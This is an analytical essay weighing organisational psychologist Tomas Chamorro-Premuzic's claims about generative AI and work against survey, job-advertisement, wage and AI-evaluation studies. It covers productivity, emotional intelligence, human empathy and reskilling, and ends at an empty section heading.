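# Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic on generative AI, work and the human skills that remain valuable

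## Who Chamorro-Premuzic is and how he thinks AI changes knowledge work

Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic is an organisational psychologist who holds professorships of business psychology at University College London and Columbia University and writes for managers. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, he has written often about how generative AI affects knowledge work, mainly in Harvard Business Review, Fast Company and Forbes. Generative AI refers to systems that produce text, images, code or other content on request. Knowledge work is work whose main product is information, analysis or decisions. He argues that machines have made answers easy to get, so people will have to earn their living by asking better questions, checking what the machines produce and dealing well with one another.

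His career has been in the business of assessing people. He was chief executive of Hogan Assessment Systems, a personality-testing company, and then joined the staffing company ManpowerGroup. The Conference Board's *Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, Ph.D* lists him as ManpowerGroup's chief talent scientist, and he later became its chief innovation officer. In November 2025 Russell Reynolds Associates (2025), which helps organisations find and assess senior executives, named him its first chief science officer. He also co-founded Deeper Signals, which sells software for measuring soft skills (general dispositions and social abilities, such as curiosity or empathy), and MyTrudy, which offers psychometric tests to job seekers. His biography on the Russell Reynolds Associates website, *Dr. Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic*, credits him with 15 books and more than 250 scientific papers.

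These companies sell staffing, testing or leadership selection, and they stand to gain if employers believe that technical know-how is losing value and character is gaining it. He also co-created Leadership Span while at Hogan, and it is now a proprietary model of Russell Reynolds. These ties are a reason to check his claims against data that other people collected, though they don't show that the claims are wrong.

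His argument predates ChatGPT, and he treats chatbots as a new example of it. His book *I, Human* came out in February 2023, but he wrote most of it at the height of the pandemic, he said in the McKinsey interview *In the ‘age of AI,’ what does it mean to be smart?* The book mainly criticizes AI that picks films, news and dates for people, which he thinks has left them more distracted and more predictable.

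### Cheap answers, and who checks them

Chamorro-Premuzic's fullest recent statement of his view of work is *At the top of the game* (2026), an essay for China Daily. He writes that AI changes work "at the level of tasks, not roles". A job is a bundle of tasks, and AI automates some of them, helps with others, and leaves a smaller and more important remainder to people.

While still at ManpowerGroup, he gave Quartz two examples. Uber's app has made it less important for drivers to know their way around a city, and more important to keep a clean car and hold a decent conversation. Recruiters had rejected the elaborate tools his innovation team built for them, but they took up generative AI before anyone suggested it, because they spend much of their day on predictable chores such as extracting information from CVs. They could then spend the time saved with clients and candidates.

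A task-by-task account describes how a job changes, but not how many people will hold it. If software takes over half the tasks of ten recruiters, their employer can give all ten more time with candidates, or keep five. The outcome depends largely on whether demand for recruiting grows as recruiting gets cheaper. The Uber example is also less comforting than it sounds, since a driver who spent years learning the streets now competes with anyone who owns a phone and a car. Chamorro-Premuzic acknowledged on a 2023 World Economic Forum podcast that people who lose old jobs don't automatically get the new ones, and that the manager of a closed shop, for example, can't simply become a cybersecurity analyst.

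Chamorro-Premuzic told McKinsey that with the world's knowledge available on demand, "there is really no advantage in being knowledgeable". He thinks the advantage goes to people who want to understand things enough to make use of that access, and who know what to ask. He borrows from creativity researchers of the 1950s and 1960s, who contrasted expertise, or having knowledge, with creativity, or finding the right question. In *Machine Learning*, a short piece for parents on the education site Character Lab, he writes that "the key role of humans is to ask rather than answer questions".

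The same piece, though, gives people a second role, supervising the machine and catching its errors. He has turned this into a classroom exercise. While many of his colleagues were banning ChatGPT from assignments, he made his students use it. He asked them for an essay on what ChatGPT gets wrong about Freud, rather than one on Freud himself. ChatGPT can produce a fluent summary in seconds, but to find the mistakes in it, students have to read Freud, or at least a reliable source on him.

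It is a good exercise, but it fits badly with the remark that knowledge confers no advantage, because spotting a mistake about the Oedipus complex requires knowing a fair amount about it. Read charitably, he seems to mean that knowledge becomes less valuable to sell but remains useful for catching mistakes, since he told Quartz that expertise is "the first human differentiator".

Even on that reading, the value of checking depends on the machine still making errors that a person can find. In 2023 he described ChatGPT's answers as quick, generic and roughly as dependable as Wikipedia's, and guessed that the technology's accuracy had a limit. That guess has not held up well. By November 2026, Hall and Myers (2026) mentioned in passing, in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, that AI was solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics at a remarkable rate. Chamorro-Premuzic did also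 warn on the podcast against taking comfort from the mistakes of version 4, and asked what version 14 would be like. As the errors become rarer and subtler, a student needs to know more about Freud to catch them, and will find fewer.

Rousse and Scapini (2026) reach a similar view of expertise in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*. They start from a philosophical model of how novices become experts and conclude that expertise is turning into the ability to guide, assess and answer for work that a machine has done. They are more worried than Chamorro-Premuzic about whether this can last, because practitioners often have to supervise work they could not do themselves, and AI may remove the apprenticeships in which people used to acquire the necessary judgment.

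In his best-known comparison, Chamorro-Premuzic said on the podcast that ChatGPT is "the intellectual equivalent of fast food", which is cheap, effortless, and not very nourishing. He said fast food also gave rise to the farm-to-table movement, increased demand for Michelin-starred chefs, and made people care enough about healthy eating that McDonald's posted calorie counts and put salads on the menu. Similarly, once everybody has had their fill of machine text, he expects some people to want better writing and thinking, and to value those who can provide it.

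This could well be right for some kinds of work, but the restaurant trade offers mixed evidence. Starred restaurants employ few people, and the fast-food industry, as he says, is still very successful. Diners can also tell quickly whether their food is good, while a company that commissions a market analysis may not find out for years, if ever, whether the analysis was good. Buyers who can't tell careful work from an imitation have little reason to pay extra for it.

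In his China Daily essay, Chamorro-Premuzic uses the term "artificial certainty" to describe how language models give coherent, confident and persuasive answers even when they are wrong. He says the danger is that people will trust these answers too much, so telling insight from "plausible nonsense" is becoming a core professional skill. Both the supervisor and the customer in his scheme need that skill to do their part.

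### The productivity that doesn't show

Chamorro-Premuzic argues that companies, for the most part, aren't getting more done even though AI now does so many tasks. In the China Daily essay, he cites survey findings presented by the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom that about 69% of firms use some form of AI, and says there is little evidence of matching gains in productivity. He says employees do the same work faster or with less effort, but rarely use the time they save for anything more valuable. He blames employers for adding AI to old processes without asking whether those processes should exist. He calls the result "performative productivity", in which the appearance of progress takes the place of real value.

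Chamorro-Premuzic suspected that much office work is pretence before he connected the idea to AI. On the 2023 podcast he quoted a colleague who had wondered, when her office shut in the pandemic, how she would now pretend to work. He added that the better paid a job is, the harder it is to know whether the person doing it is any good. He made the same point in an April 2025 Fast Company column, the opening of which is reposted in LeadingAge Ohio's *The Difference in Working and Pretending to Work* (2025), and asked whether knowledge workers who merely instruct AI agents are still working. Another Fast Company column, "How AI is exposing the BS economy", followed on 27 August 2025, according to an aggregator page, QOSHE's *Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic*.

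He uses the verb from that title again in the China Daily essay, writing that AI "will not replace leaders but will expose them". It seems a little odd that AI would make empty work both easier to produce and easier to see, but both may be true for different managers. A manager who counts reports and slides will see a lot of progress, while one who can judge their content will notice that, now everyone's slides are polished, some have no substance.

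The survey comes from *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper by Bloom and twelve co-authors (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). Senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia answered the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through panels that central banks run. The 69% figure is an average across the four countries. 89% of the executives reported that AI had had no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee, at their own firm over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average and reduce employment by 0.7%.

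So he correctly reports the survey's findings on adoption and productivity. The paper's four main results cover how many firms use AI, how much the executives use it themselves, what effects it has had so far and what effects they expect. None of these results covers what employees do with the hours they save, so the reader has only his word for the claim about saved time.

This matters because there are more ordinary explanations for flat productivity. The executives in the survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and if their staff use it as little, there may not be much saved time to waste. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, found that adoption was growing rapidly but most firms used AI either not very intensively or not at all. A firm where people save five hours a week and waste them will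 report the same sales per employee as a firm where hardly anyone uses AI, and only data on how people spend their time could distinguish the two.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), who surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, did find gains in labour productivity, which varied by sector. Yotzov and colleagues themselves cite experiments and workplace studies with large gains on particular tasks, such as writing and customer support. We would expect large gains on single tasks and small ones for whole firms if Chamorro-Premuzic is right that companies haven't redesigned their work, but also if they simply haven't got round to it yet.

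That second reading is closer to the view of Jason Furman, an economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's large economic model to estimate how different the American economy would be without the boom in data centres. He found that the construction and equipment had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, since most of the equipment is imported, and that the rise in share prices brought the total to about 0.6%. These figures measure demand from spending on buildings and chips and from shareholders feeling richer, not the return on using AI. They would be much the same if nobody had yet done anything useful with the machines. Furman left productivity out of the simulation. He believes that AI has begun to raise it a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

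The economist Furman and the psychologist Chamorro-Premuzic roughly agree on the size of the gain but disagree about why it is small. In July 2026 Feng (2026), a journalist for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") that Furman roughly divides companies into three groups. Some are less productive for now because they are paying people to work out how to use AI and haven't yet seen results. Most haven't applied it on any scale. Perhaps 10% have found out how to use it and are gaining markedly. Furman is fairly optimistic and expects the rest to follow. He thinks the weak figures reflect an early stage of learning and will improve, whereas Chamorro-Premuzic's explanation implies they could persist for as long as managers reward the appearance of progress. Figures from 2026 can't show which explanation is right, though another few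 years of flat results among heavy users would be evidence against Furman's.

### Judgment that "no algorithm can substitute for"

Chamorro-Premuzic thinks it is up to leaders to decide what work should exist. In the China Daily essay, he writes that this takes "a level of judgment that no algorithm can substitute for". He doesn't claim that leaders generally have this judgment. Much of the essay complains that organisations promote confident and charismatic people, and he wants them to use data and AI to choose leaders better. He presents these tools as help for human decision-makers, not a replacement. Still, choosing leaders is about as consequential a judgment as a company makes, and he told Quartz "You need AI" for it because intuition and human expertise are not enough.

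Nobody seems to have properly tested chief executives against language models. The closest evidence comes from attempts to measure what scientists call taste in research, the ability to tell what is worth trying.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of it in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing data for training a model, and gave each to AI models and human experts. The contestant described an experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same one for everybody, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results. The contestant then decided what to try next. This continued until the contestant had used 40 hours on a single high-end AI chip or 120 hours had passed. The score measured how efficiently the contestant used chip time compared with the expert. A contestant that needs 10 hours of chip time to get as far as the expert got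 in 20 has a multiplier of 2.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and kept only the best human attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat that standard with a multiplier of 2.3, though with a wide 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

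That is judgment in the ordinary sense of the word. Much of the work of a manager who tests prices or advertisements is deciding what to try next on a limited budget and what to conclude from the last attempt. But Jaffe and Sherburn gave every contestant a ready-made problem and a fast, clean measure of success. When they withheld the measure on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54. (With only four problems, the drop could be chance, and the experts were never tested without the measure.) The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck, and none of the 540 classified model submissions contained an invented idea. Leaders rarely get a clean measure of success. For example, a company enters a new market only once, and its leaders can still disagree years later about whether the move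 worked.

Choosing which problem to work on is closer to what Chamorro-Premuzic has in mind, and the models do less well at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers score proposals for AI safety studies, discuss their disagreements and score again. They kept 92 pairs from the judgments the researchers felt strongly about, each with a preferred proposal. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The task resembles executives choosing which of two projects to fund from written proposals.

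Hall and Myers found a similar split in political science. They had 19 models propose studies of American politics. Graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of published papers by Jim Snyder, a leading figure in the field, without knowing which was which. Almost all of the models released in 2026 beat the papers on research design, but they mostly lost on whether the question was worth asking. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared more than 90,000 machine-written proposals with the work researchers went on to publish in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of that work but fell far behind on the concrete approaches.

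These results support Chamorro-Premuzic's advice, which he has given since 2023, that people should specialise in questions, but less strongly than they appear to, because all three studies use human opinion or behaviour as the standard. A model that disagreed with the researchers in *TASTE* would lose marks even if it was right. Hall and Myers noticed that their human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were good, and wondered whether people value a question partly because a person thought of it. If so, the human lead in asking questions may last, but for a reason that has little to do with better judgment.

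Taken literally, "no algorithm" is too strong. Where the goal is fixed and results come back quickly, an algorithm already substitutes for some expert judgment, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Where the goal is in dispute, people were still ahead in late 2026, by a margin that is hard to interpret, and no one has directly tested the case of a chief executive. Rousse and Scapini give a stronger reason to keep a person in charge, which is that somebody has to vouch for the result and answer for what goes wrong. A board can dismiss a chief executive for a bad decision but can't do anything comparable to a language model. That reason would hold however well the models scored, but it concerns responsibility, while Chamorro-Premuzic's point was about ability.

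## The claim that curiosity, humility, emotional intelligence and critical thinking set people apart

Chamorro-Premuzic has listed the qualities people should cultivate in response to AI several times, and the list has changed. In Fast Company's *If we don’t develop these 4 human traits, ChatGPT can replace us* (2023), he and Sunny Lee, who teaches organisational behaviour at University College London, chose humility, curiosity, self-awareness and empathy. *3 Superhuman Talents AI will not replace*, which he wrote for HBR in May 2023 with Reece Akhtar, another business psychologist, lists curiosity, humility and emotional intelligence. Emotional intelligence, or EQ, is the ability to perceive, understand and manage one's own and other people's emotions. The China Daily essay of May 2026 lists critical thinking, creativity, social influence and ethical reasoning.

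| Trait | Fast Company, 2023 | Chamorro-Premuzic and Akhtar, HBR, 2023 | Chamorro-Premuzic, China Daily, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | People too proud to learn from AI are easier to replace | AI shows people what they already agree with, which makes them overconfident | Not listed |
| Curiosity | Facts are everywhere, so asking and vetting matter more | Algorithms make people predictable, and curious people learn to use the tools | Not listed |
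| Self-awareness | Technology brings out impulsiveness and bias, which people need to notice in themselves | Treated as part of humility | Not listed |
| Empathy or EQ | It helps well-being and holds society together | AI mechanises intellectual work, so more of the job is coordinating with others | Only as "social influence" |
| Critical thinking, creativity, ethical reasoning | Not listed | Not listed | AI takes over routine cognitive tasks (one reason for the whole list) |

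Most of the reasons from 2023 concern what AI does to people. Algorithms flatter and distract their users, as he had argued in *I, Human*, so users should work on the qualities that the algorithms wear down. That may be good advice for living, but it doesn't help an employer decide whom to pay. By 2026 the reason concerns the work left for people once machines handle routine thinking, and according to the essay, the value of human work is moving towards "judgment, decision-making and problem framing".

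The change is partly one of labels, since the Fast Company article already put vetting information and making smart decisions under curiosity. But it also has him claiming a human advantage in an area he had conceded to machines. Critical thinking is much closer to IQ than to EQ, and in 2023 he told the World Economic Forum podcast that "the IQ battle is probably lost against machines" and that EQ was where people could still stand out.

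The articles also don't separate three claims that need different evidence: that AI can't do these things, that it can only imitate them, and that people who have them will be worth more. A machine could fake sympathy so well that clients stop caring whether it comes from a person. Or it could be bad at sympathy, and kind people might still earn no more than before because there are plenty of them.

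### What the machines know about feelings

In the HBR article, Chamorro-Premuzic and Akhtar write that AI "has yet to successfully mimic" curiosity and can't be humble or self-aware. A few lines later they praise AI for being "incredibly good at adapting and accepting feedback" and tell readers to be more like it. Accepting feedback is much of what they mean by humility in practice, so AI seems to have at least the useful part of humility. They make their strongest claim about emotional intelligence, which they say will stay "quintessentially and uniquely human".

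For *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five emotional intelligence tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, in December 2024 and January 2025. Each item describes a situation and offers a choice of answers. In one, a colleague you like tells you that he is losing his job and that you will take over his projects, and he starts to cry ten minutes before your next meeting. The possible answers include listening until he calms down and risking being late, cancelling the meeting to take him for coffee, and telling him you'll find time another day. The tests' designers had set the correct answers using expert judgment or theories of emotion and conflict.

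Each model took each test ten times. On average the models got 81% right, against 56% for the people in the studies that first validated the tests. Every model scored more than one standard deviation above the human average. ChatGPT-4 then wrote new versions of all five tests, and 467 people who took an old and a new version found them equally hard.

The people in that comparison were mostly undergraduates, so we don't know how experienced nurses or managers would have done. The scenarios for three of the tests are online, and the models may have seen them in training. Such exposure probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the models averaged 86% on a test of handling one's own emotions, whose items are copyrighted, and ChatGPT-4 could write usable new items.

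The bigger limitation is that these are written, multiple-choice tests. Schlegel and colleagues left out the part of one test on reading emotions from nonverbal cues. In the items on handling one's own emotions, test-takers choose which thoughts would help after an unfair complaint from the boss. In real life they would need to have those thoughts while angry, and many people who know the right answer on a test still act on their anger.

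AI can do emotional intelligence if that means identifying what people probably feel and what would help. Models nearly two years old already scored higher on this than the average student. On the podcast, Chamorro-Premuzic answered complaints that ChatGPT wasn't empathetic with "neither are most humans by the looks of it". The human average of 56% supports him, but it also makes "uniquely human" an odd description of emotional intelligence.

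### Whether it matters who is sympathetic

His other claim, that AI will not care as humans can, is harder to refute with a test. The HBR article grants that AI may learn to "fake empathy and consideration". But in Fast Company's *What is a human’s place in the AI future of work?*, a write-up of a 2023 podcast, he says that even much better versions of ChatGPT will "still not give a damn in the way that humans can". He expects that people will always crave understanding from other humans.

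Even if he is right that the machine feels nothing, customers may not mind. A call-centre worker reading a scripted apology may feel nothing for the fortieth angry caller of the day, and the caller may still hang up satisfied. For the labour market, the useful question is whether people value the same words less when they think a machine wrote them.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, a 2025 paper by Rubin, Li and colleagues, reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. According to a summary by the Hebrew University, participants rated the same messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had sent them. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* adds that some would wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get a chatbot's at once. Participants also rated a supposedly human reply lower when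 they suspected that AI had helped to write it. A bereaved employee may therefore value a manager's condolence note much less if they suspect that ChatGPT drafted it.

The penalty doesn't always appear. In the first experiment of *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants read relationship advice, some from people and some from AI, with labels that were sometimes false. They rated the AI's advice higher for overall quality, understanding and apparent wish to help, whatever the label. Perhaps this is because readers can judge advice by whether it sounds useful, while the value of a condolence depends more on who offers it.

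Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, made the test more realistic by letting people choose between honestly labelled human and AI replies. Participants imagined a painful event, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. They picked a reply from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI", read it and rated it. The 152 people in the first study picked the human deck 57% of the time. In the next two studies, with nearly 200 students each, the figures were 58% and 62%.

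Yet when participants did choose the AI's replies, they liked them better than the human ones. In the first study the gap was about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, and participants thought the AI had put in more effort. The human replies came from five undergraduate research assistants who each had to write 40, which may explain why theirs seemed to show less effort. When Wenger and colleagues used better human replies in the third study, some of them written by trained crisis responders, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points but still favoured the AI.

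These results support Chamorro-Premuzic's belief that people want other people, but the preference is mild. A 58% to 42% split is far from a craving, and neither option required people to give anything up. The willingness to wait for days is better evidence, because waiting is inconvenient.

### Why an advantage may not be worth much

In his China Daily essay, Chamorro-Premuzic says that people's "comparative advantage" lies in the four traits he lists. Economists use that phrase for the party that gives up the least other output to do a task, even if another party does it better. Test scores can't refute his claim on that definition, because AI could beat people at everything, including sympathy, and people would still have a comparative advantage in something. But having a comparative advantage in a task doesn't determine whether it pays, as an invented example shows.

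Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or handle 20 client calls in an hour, while a person can write 2 reports or handle 1 call. The AI is better at both, but each call it takes means 5 fewer reports, compared with only 2 fewer when the person takes it. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in calls and should leave the reports to the AI, much as Chamorro-Premuzic recommends.

Now suppose an hour of the AI costs $1 and anyone can buy as many hours as they like. The AI can produce a call for 5 cents, so unless clients will pay extra for a human, nobody will pay the person more than 5 cents for an hour's work. The person would still earn more from calls than from writing reports, which would bring in 2 cents an hour. For the person to earn $20 an hour, either the AI would have to cost $400 an hour or clients would have to pay $19.95 more per call to speak to a human.

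The example changes if AI hours are limited. If each report sells for $1, every call the AI takes then costs its owner $5 in lost report sales, so it would be worth paying a person up to $5 to take the call instead. The claim that human traits will gain value therefore holds only if computing power stays expensive compared with what it can produce, or if enough customers will pay for a human because it is a human. The essay gives no argument for either condition. The experiments on empathy make the second plausible for some services, but participants in the choice studies did not have to pay the extra $19.95.

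Some relationships may well be worth that. In ABC News' *The skills people still perform better than AI, according to workplace experts* (2026), an Associated Press story, Marco Iansiti of Harvard Business School gives the example of clients who have bought from the same salespeople for ten years and trust them. He also says he wouldn't have wanted a robot instead of the nurse who looked after him in hospital. But many client calls are about a late delivery, and few people would pay $20 for a sincere answer to one of those.

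### Critical thinking, as workers report it

Chamorro-Premuzic added critical thinking to his list of human advantages in 2026, arguing that AI sounds certain even when it is wrong. Critical thinking is an advantage here only if people check what AI tells them.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. They collected 936 examples of tasks. For each one, participants said whether they had done any critical thinking, and whether AI had made six kinds of mental activity, from recalling facts to evaluating ideas, easier or harder.

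Participants reported thinking critically in about 60% of the examples. A nurse checked a ChatGPT pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines, but a sales representative with a daily quota said there wasn't much room to ponder the results. Most participants said AI made thinking take less effort, with shares ranging from 55% for evaluating ideas to 79% for understanding and organising them. The remaining effort had often shifted, for example from gathering information to verifying it.

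People reported less critical thinking the more confident they were that the AI could do a task, and more critical thinking the more confident they were that they could do it themselves. This fits Chamorro-Premuzic's warning about trusting machines too much and, like his Freud exercise, suggests that people check AI's work best in fields they already know.

These findings are based on self-reports. Lee and colleagues did not watch anyone work or assess the results, and they noticed that some participants confused less effort overall with less effort at thinking critically. A worker may report a lot of critical thinking after reading an answer three times and missing the error, or none after glancing at a good answer and rightly accepting it. The survey also can't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less, since an easy task could make people more confident in AI and require less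 thought. About 72% of participants were under 35, and all were fluent in English.

Even so, in four out of ten examples these workers recalled no critical thinking. Many said the task was trivial, which is often a good reason. Others blamed a lack of time or said checking was somebody else's job. If that is typical, an employer who wants more critical thinking may have to adjust quotas before changing the staff.

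Jobs that call for critical thinking also tend to be more exposed to AI. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compared how much AI could affect different occupations with the skills that a US government database rates as important for them. Critical thinking was among the four skills most strongly linked to exposure, along with writing, reading comprehension and speaking. Exposure can mean that AI helps with a job or that it replaces part of it, so this doesn't prove that critical thinkers will lose out.

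### What employers ask for and pay for

Employers say they want these skills. In *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills* (2025), Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues note that annual surveys consistently find employers naming cognitive and social skills among the most important and the hardest to find. Maria Flynn, who runs the workforce charity Jobs for the Future, said in the Associated Press story carried by ABC News that the skills most resistant to AI are "the most distinctly human". Such opinions take little effort to give. Job advertisements are slightly better evidence, because employers have to decide what to put in them, and wages are better evidence still.

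Gulati and colleagues studied seven million job advertisements from 595 American public companies. They compared jobs that began to require generative AI with jobs that didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. In the jobs that adopted it, social skills fell by 3.4% as a share of all skills listed, relative to the other jobs, while the share of cognitive skills held steady. Employers still asked for social skills but had added requirements in finance, human resources and law, mostly for people who weren't managers and didn't work in those departments. Gulati and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that AI lets employees handle matters they would once have taken to a specialist.

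That is close to the opposite of what the HBR article predicted. Chamorro-Premuzic and Akhtar expected AI to shift work "from doing to coordinating", with more time in meetings and more need to be likeable. But an engineer who can draft her own contract relies on one fewer colleague, so she has less need to be likeable. The drop is small, though, and advertisements don't list everything that matters in a job. For example, few of them ever mentioned humility.

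*Complement or substitute?* (Mäkelä, Bone and colleagues, 2024) seems more encouraging. In ten million American job advertisements from 2018 to 2024, employers were more likely to ask for analytical thinking, teamwork and resilience in jobs that required AI skills than in other jobs. This can be true alongside Gulati and colleagues' findings, because they followed the same jobs as they changed, while Mäkelä and colleagues compared AI jobs with other jobs. Employers may have always wanted analytical people for jobs building AI systems.

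*Complement or substitute?* reports "meaningful wage premiums" in its abstract, but among AI jobs it found a reliable premium for only one human skill, resilience. AI jobs that asked for resilience advertised salaries about 5% higher. The other skills, including analytical thinking and teamwork, had no reliable premium. Ethics, which is on Chamorro-Premuzic's 2026 list, wasn't significantly more common in AI jobs than in other jobs. Where AI jobs were more common, American employers asked for customer service less often in their other jobs, although the invented example had presented it as a skill that would be left to people.

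Employers are currently advertising more money for knowing how to use or build AI than for the qualities that AI supposedly lacks. The World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality* (2026) reports on more than ten million British job advertisements, in which candidates with AI skills could expect salaries 23% higher than comparable candidates without them. The premium was about 13% for a master's degree and 8% for a bachelor's. The AI premium may not last once more people have the skills.

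Research on earnings gives more support to the value of soft skills. Navarini (2026), in *Changes in Returns to Multidimensional Skills across Cohorts*, measured the skills of young Germans at 17 and followed their early careers. The direct wage return to social skills rose by 6 percentage points across recent cohorts. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Wage Growth of Less Educated Workers*, matched British workers to their employers and found that many people with little formal education saw their pay grow over time in jobs that depend on teamwork and communication, especially where their colleagues were better educated. Both papers show that social skills raise pay, which was true before ChatGPT. Neither separates the effect of AI from other influences on wages, so it remains unclear whether AI has increased the return to these skills.

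## The reskilling proposals from his ManpowerGroup years

Chamorro-Premuzic developed much of his advice on retraining before ChatGPT's release, while working at ManpowerGroup with Becky Frankiewicz, then president of the company's North American business. Reskilling means training people for a different job, and upskilling means training them to do their present job better. In their HBR articles, they argue that who is trained matters more than which course they take.

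### Choosing people who want to learn

Chamorro-Premuzic and Frankiewicz (2019), in *Does Higher Education Still Prepare People for Jobs?*, argue against using university degrees as a hiring filter. They say a degree raises earnings by over 20% in sub-Saharan Africa, where few people have one, but by only 9% in Scandinavia, where 40% of adults do. Employers take a degree as a sign of intellectual ability, yet education is only weakly correlated with job performance, and rich families can buy their children a better chance of getting into an elite college. They recommend that employers use psychological tests instead and look for learnability ("having a hungry mind"), ManpowerGroup's term for the desire and ability to learn new skills.

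The next article, *Digital Transformation Is About Talent, Not Technology*, which the two wrote during the pandemic, turns this into a rule. They choose people with high learnability, match their interests to the technical skills now in demand, and teach those skills expecting them to go out of date. They write that "technical competence is temporary, but intellectual curiosity must be permanent." They say universities are too slow to solve the problem, because by the time one has noticed a shortage and launched a course, it is helping to create a surplus.

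There is no sign of a joint article after 2022, though Chamorro-Premuzic was still citing their earlier work the following year.

### Pre-skilling and the store manager

Chamorro-Premuzic argues in *5 Ways to Develop Talent for an Unpredictable Future*, which he wrote alone, that companies need "pre-skilling", his term for preparing people before anyone knows which skills will be needed. His example is again the displaced store manager who can't simply become a cybersecurity analyst. HBR published the article on 9 October 2023, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* page.

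Under the earlier rule, an employer would test the store manager for curiosity after her store had closed and, if she did well, put her on a course in whatever was then in demand. Pre-skilling would have to start years before the store closed. Her employer couldn't teach her cybersecurity that early, because it wouldn't know she would need it.

Chamorro-Premuzic makes five recommendations to employers. They should hire and promote people for their potential, such as learning ability and resilience, rather than for their record. They should give people frank feedback based on tests, company data and colleagues' ratings. They should broaden people's abilities instead of building on their strengths, since anyone outside the top 1% of a field is better off as "a jack of all trades". They should invest in middle managers, who he says account for 30 to 40% of a team's performance. They should choose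 leaders less for past performance, technical expertise and fit with the company's culture, and more for curiosity, integrity and skill with people.

Most of this would help the store manager only if she was already the sort of person he wants companies to pick. Feedback might help, but he says two-thirds of attempts at it don't produce the desired results. Broadening is more promising. A year running the chain's online orders would help her if she later applied for a job in digital marketing, but much less for one in cybersecurity. Broadening also fits badly with his view that people need expertise to catch a machine's mistakes, because a generalist would miss many of them.

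The article also doesn't explain why her employer would pay. If the company expects to close the store, most of the benefit from her new skills will go to whoever hires her next.

A curious store manager may still need a certificate to move into a growing occupation. In *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million Americans in shrinking occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of growing jobs require credentials or certifications. Demand for resilience, curiosity and willingness to learn has tripled since 2022, as Chamorro-Premuzic would have predicted, but a hospital still won't employ the store manager as a nurse without a licence. A column in the Miami Herald called a similar set of human skills from Randstad, another staffing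 company, "a list of desirable traits, not a transition plan for laid-off workers". That criticism would be a little harsh on Chamorro-Premuzic, who at least wants companies to start early, but his plan is mostly for employers too.

### The 58% who expected more jobs

Reskilling people for new jobs is worthwhile only if those jobs appear. Chamorro-Premuzic says the data are "rather clear" that AI is eliminating some jobs but "creating many more". He cites a ManpowerGroup finding that 58% of employers see AI as a net creator of jobs.

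The number comes from a survey of about 39,000 employers in March and April 2023. ManpowerGroup's press release, *58% of Employers Believe Artificial Intelligence and Virtual Reality Will Be Job Creators* (2023), covers a group of emerging technologies that also includes blockchain. Experis, the ManpowerGroup company that published the full report, states the result more narrowly, saying that these employers believed AI and virtual reality would create more jobs in their own organisation.

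The 58% is a forecast that employers made within months of ChatGPT's release, and it covers more than AI. It is also a share of employers rather than jobs. If 58 small firms each hire one person and 42 large firms each lay off ten, 58% of employers have created jobs, but the total number of jobs has fallen by 362.

Those numbers are invented, but large and small firms do seem to be moving in different directions. De Lima, Johnston and Malin of S&P Global reported in 2026 that, in a worldwide survey of businesses, the share that had cut staff because of AI in the previous 12 months was 5 percentage points higher than the share that had added staff. For the year ahead, small firms expected a net gain of 3 points and large firms a net loss of 13. These are still counts of firms, and the balance is only slightly negative. Most of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect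 on employment.

ManpowerGroup repeated its question a year after the first survey, this time about AI and machine learning only. *Despite Challenges, 55% of Employers Predict Increased Hiring Amid AI Adoption* reported that 55% of employers expected to employ more people within two years because of the technology, and 18% expected to employ fewer. That period ended in 2026. The S&P survey offers no support for "many more" jobs, though it covered different firms and so can't show that these employers were wrong. AI may be creating work at firms that such surveys don't connect with it, such as data centre builders, but detecting that would require job counts rather than opinions.

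### What hiring tests can and can't do

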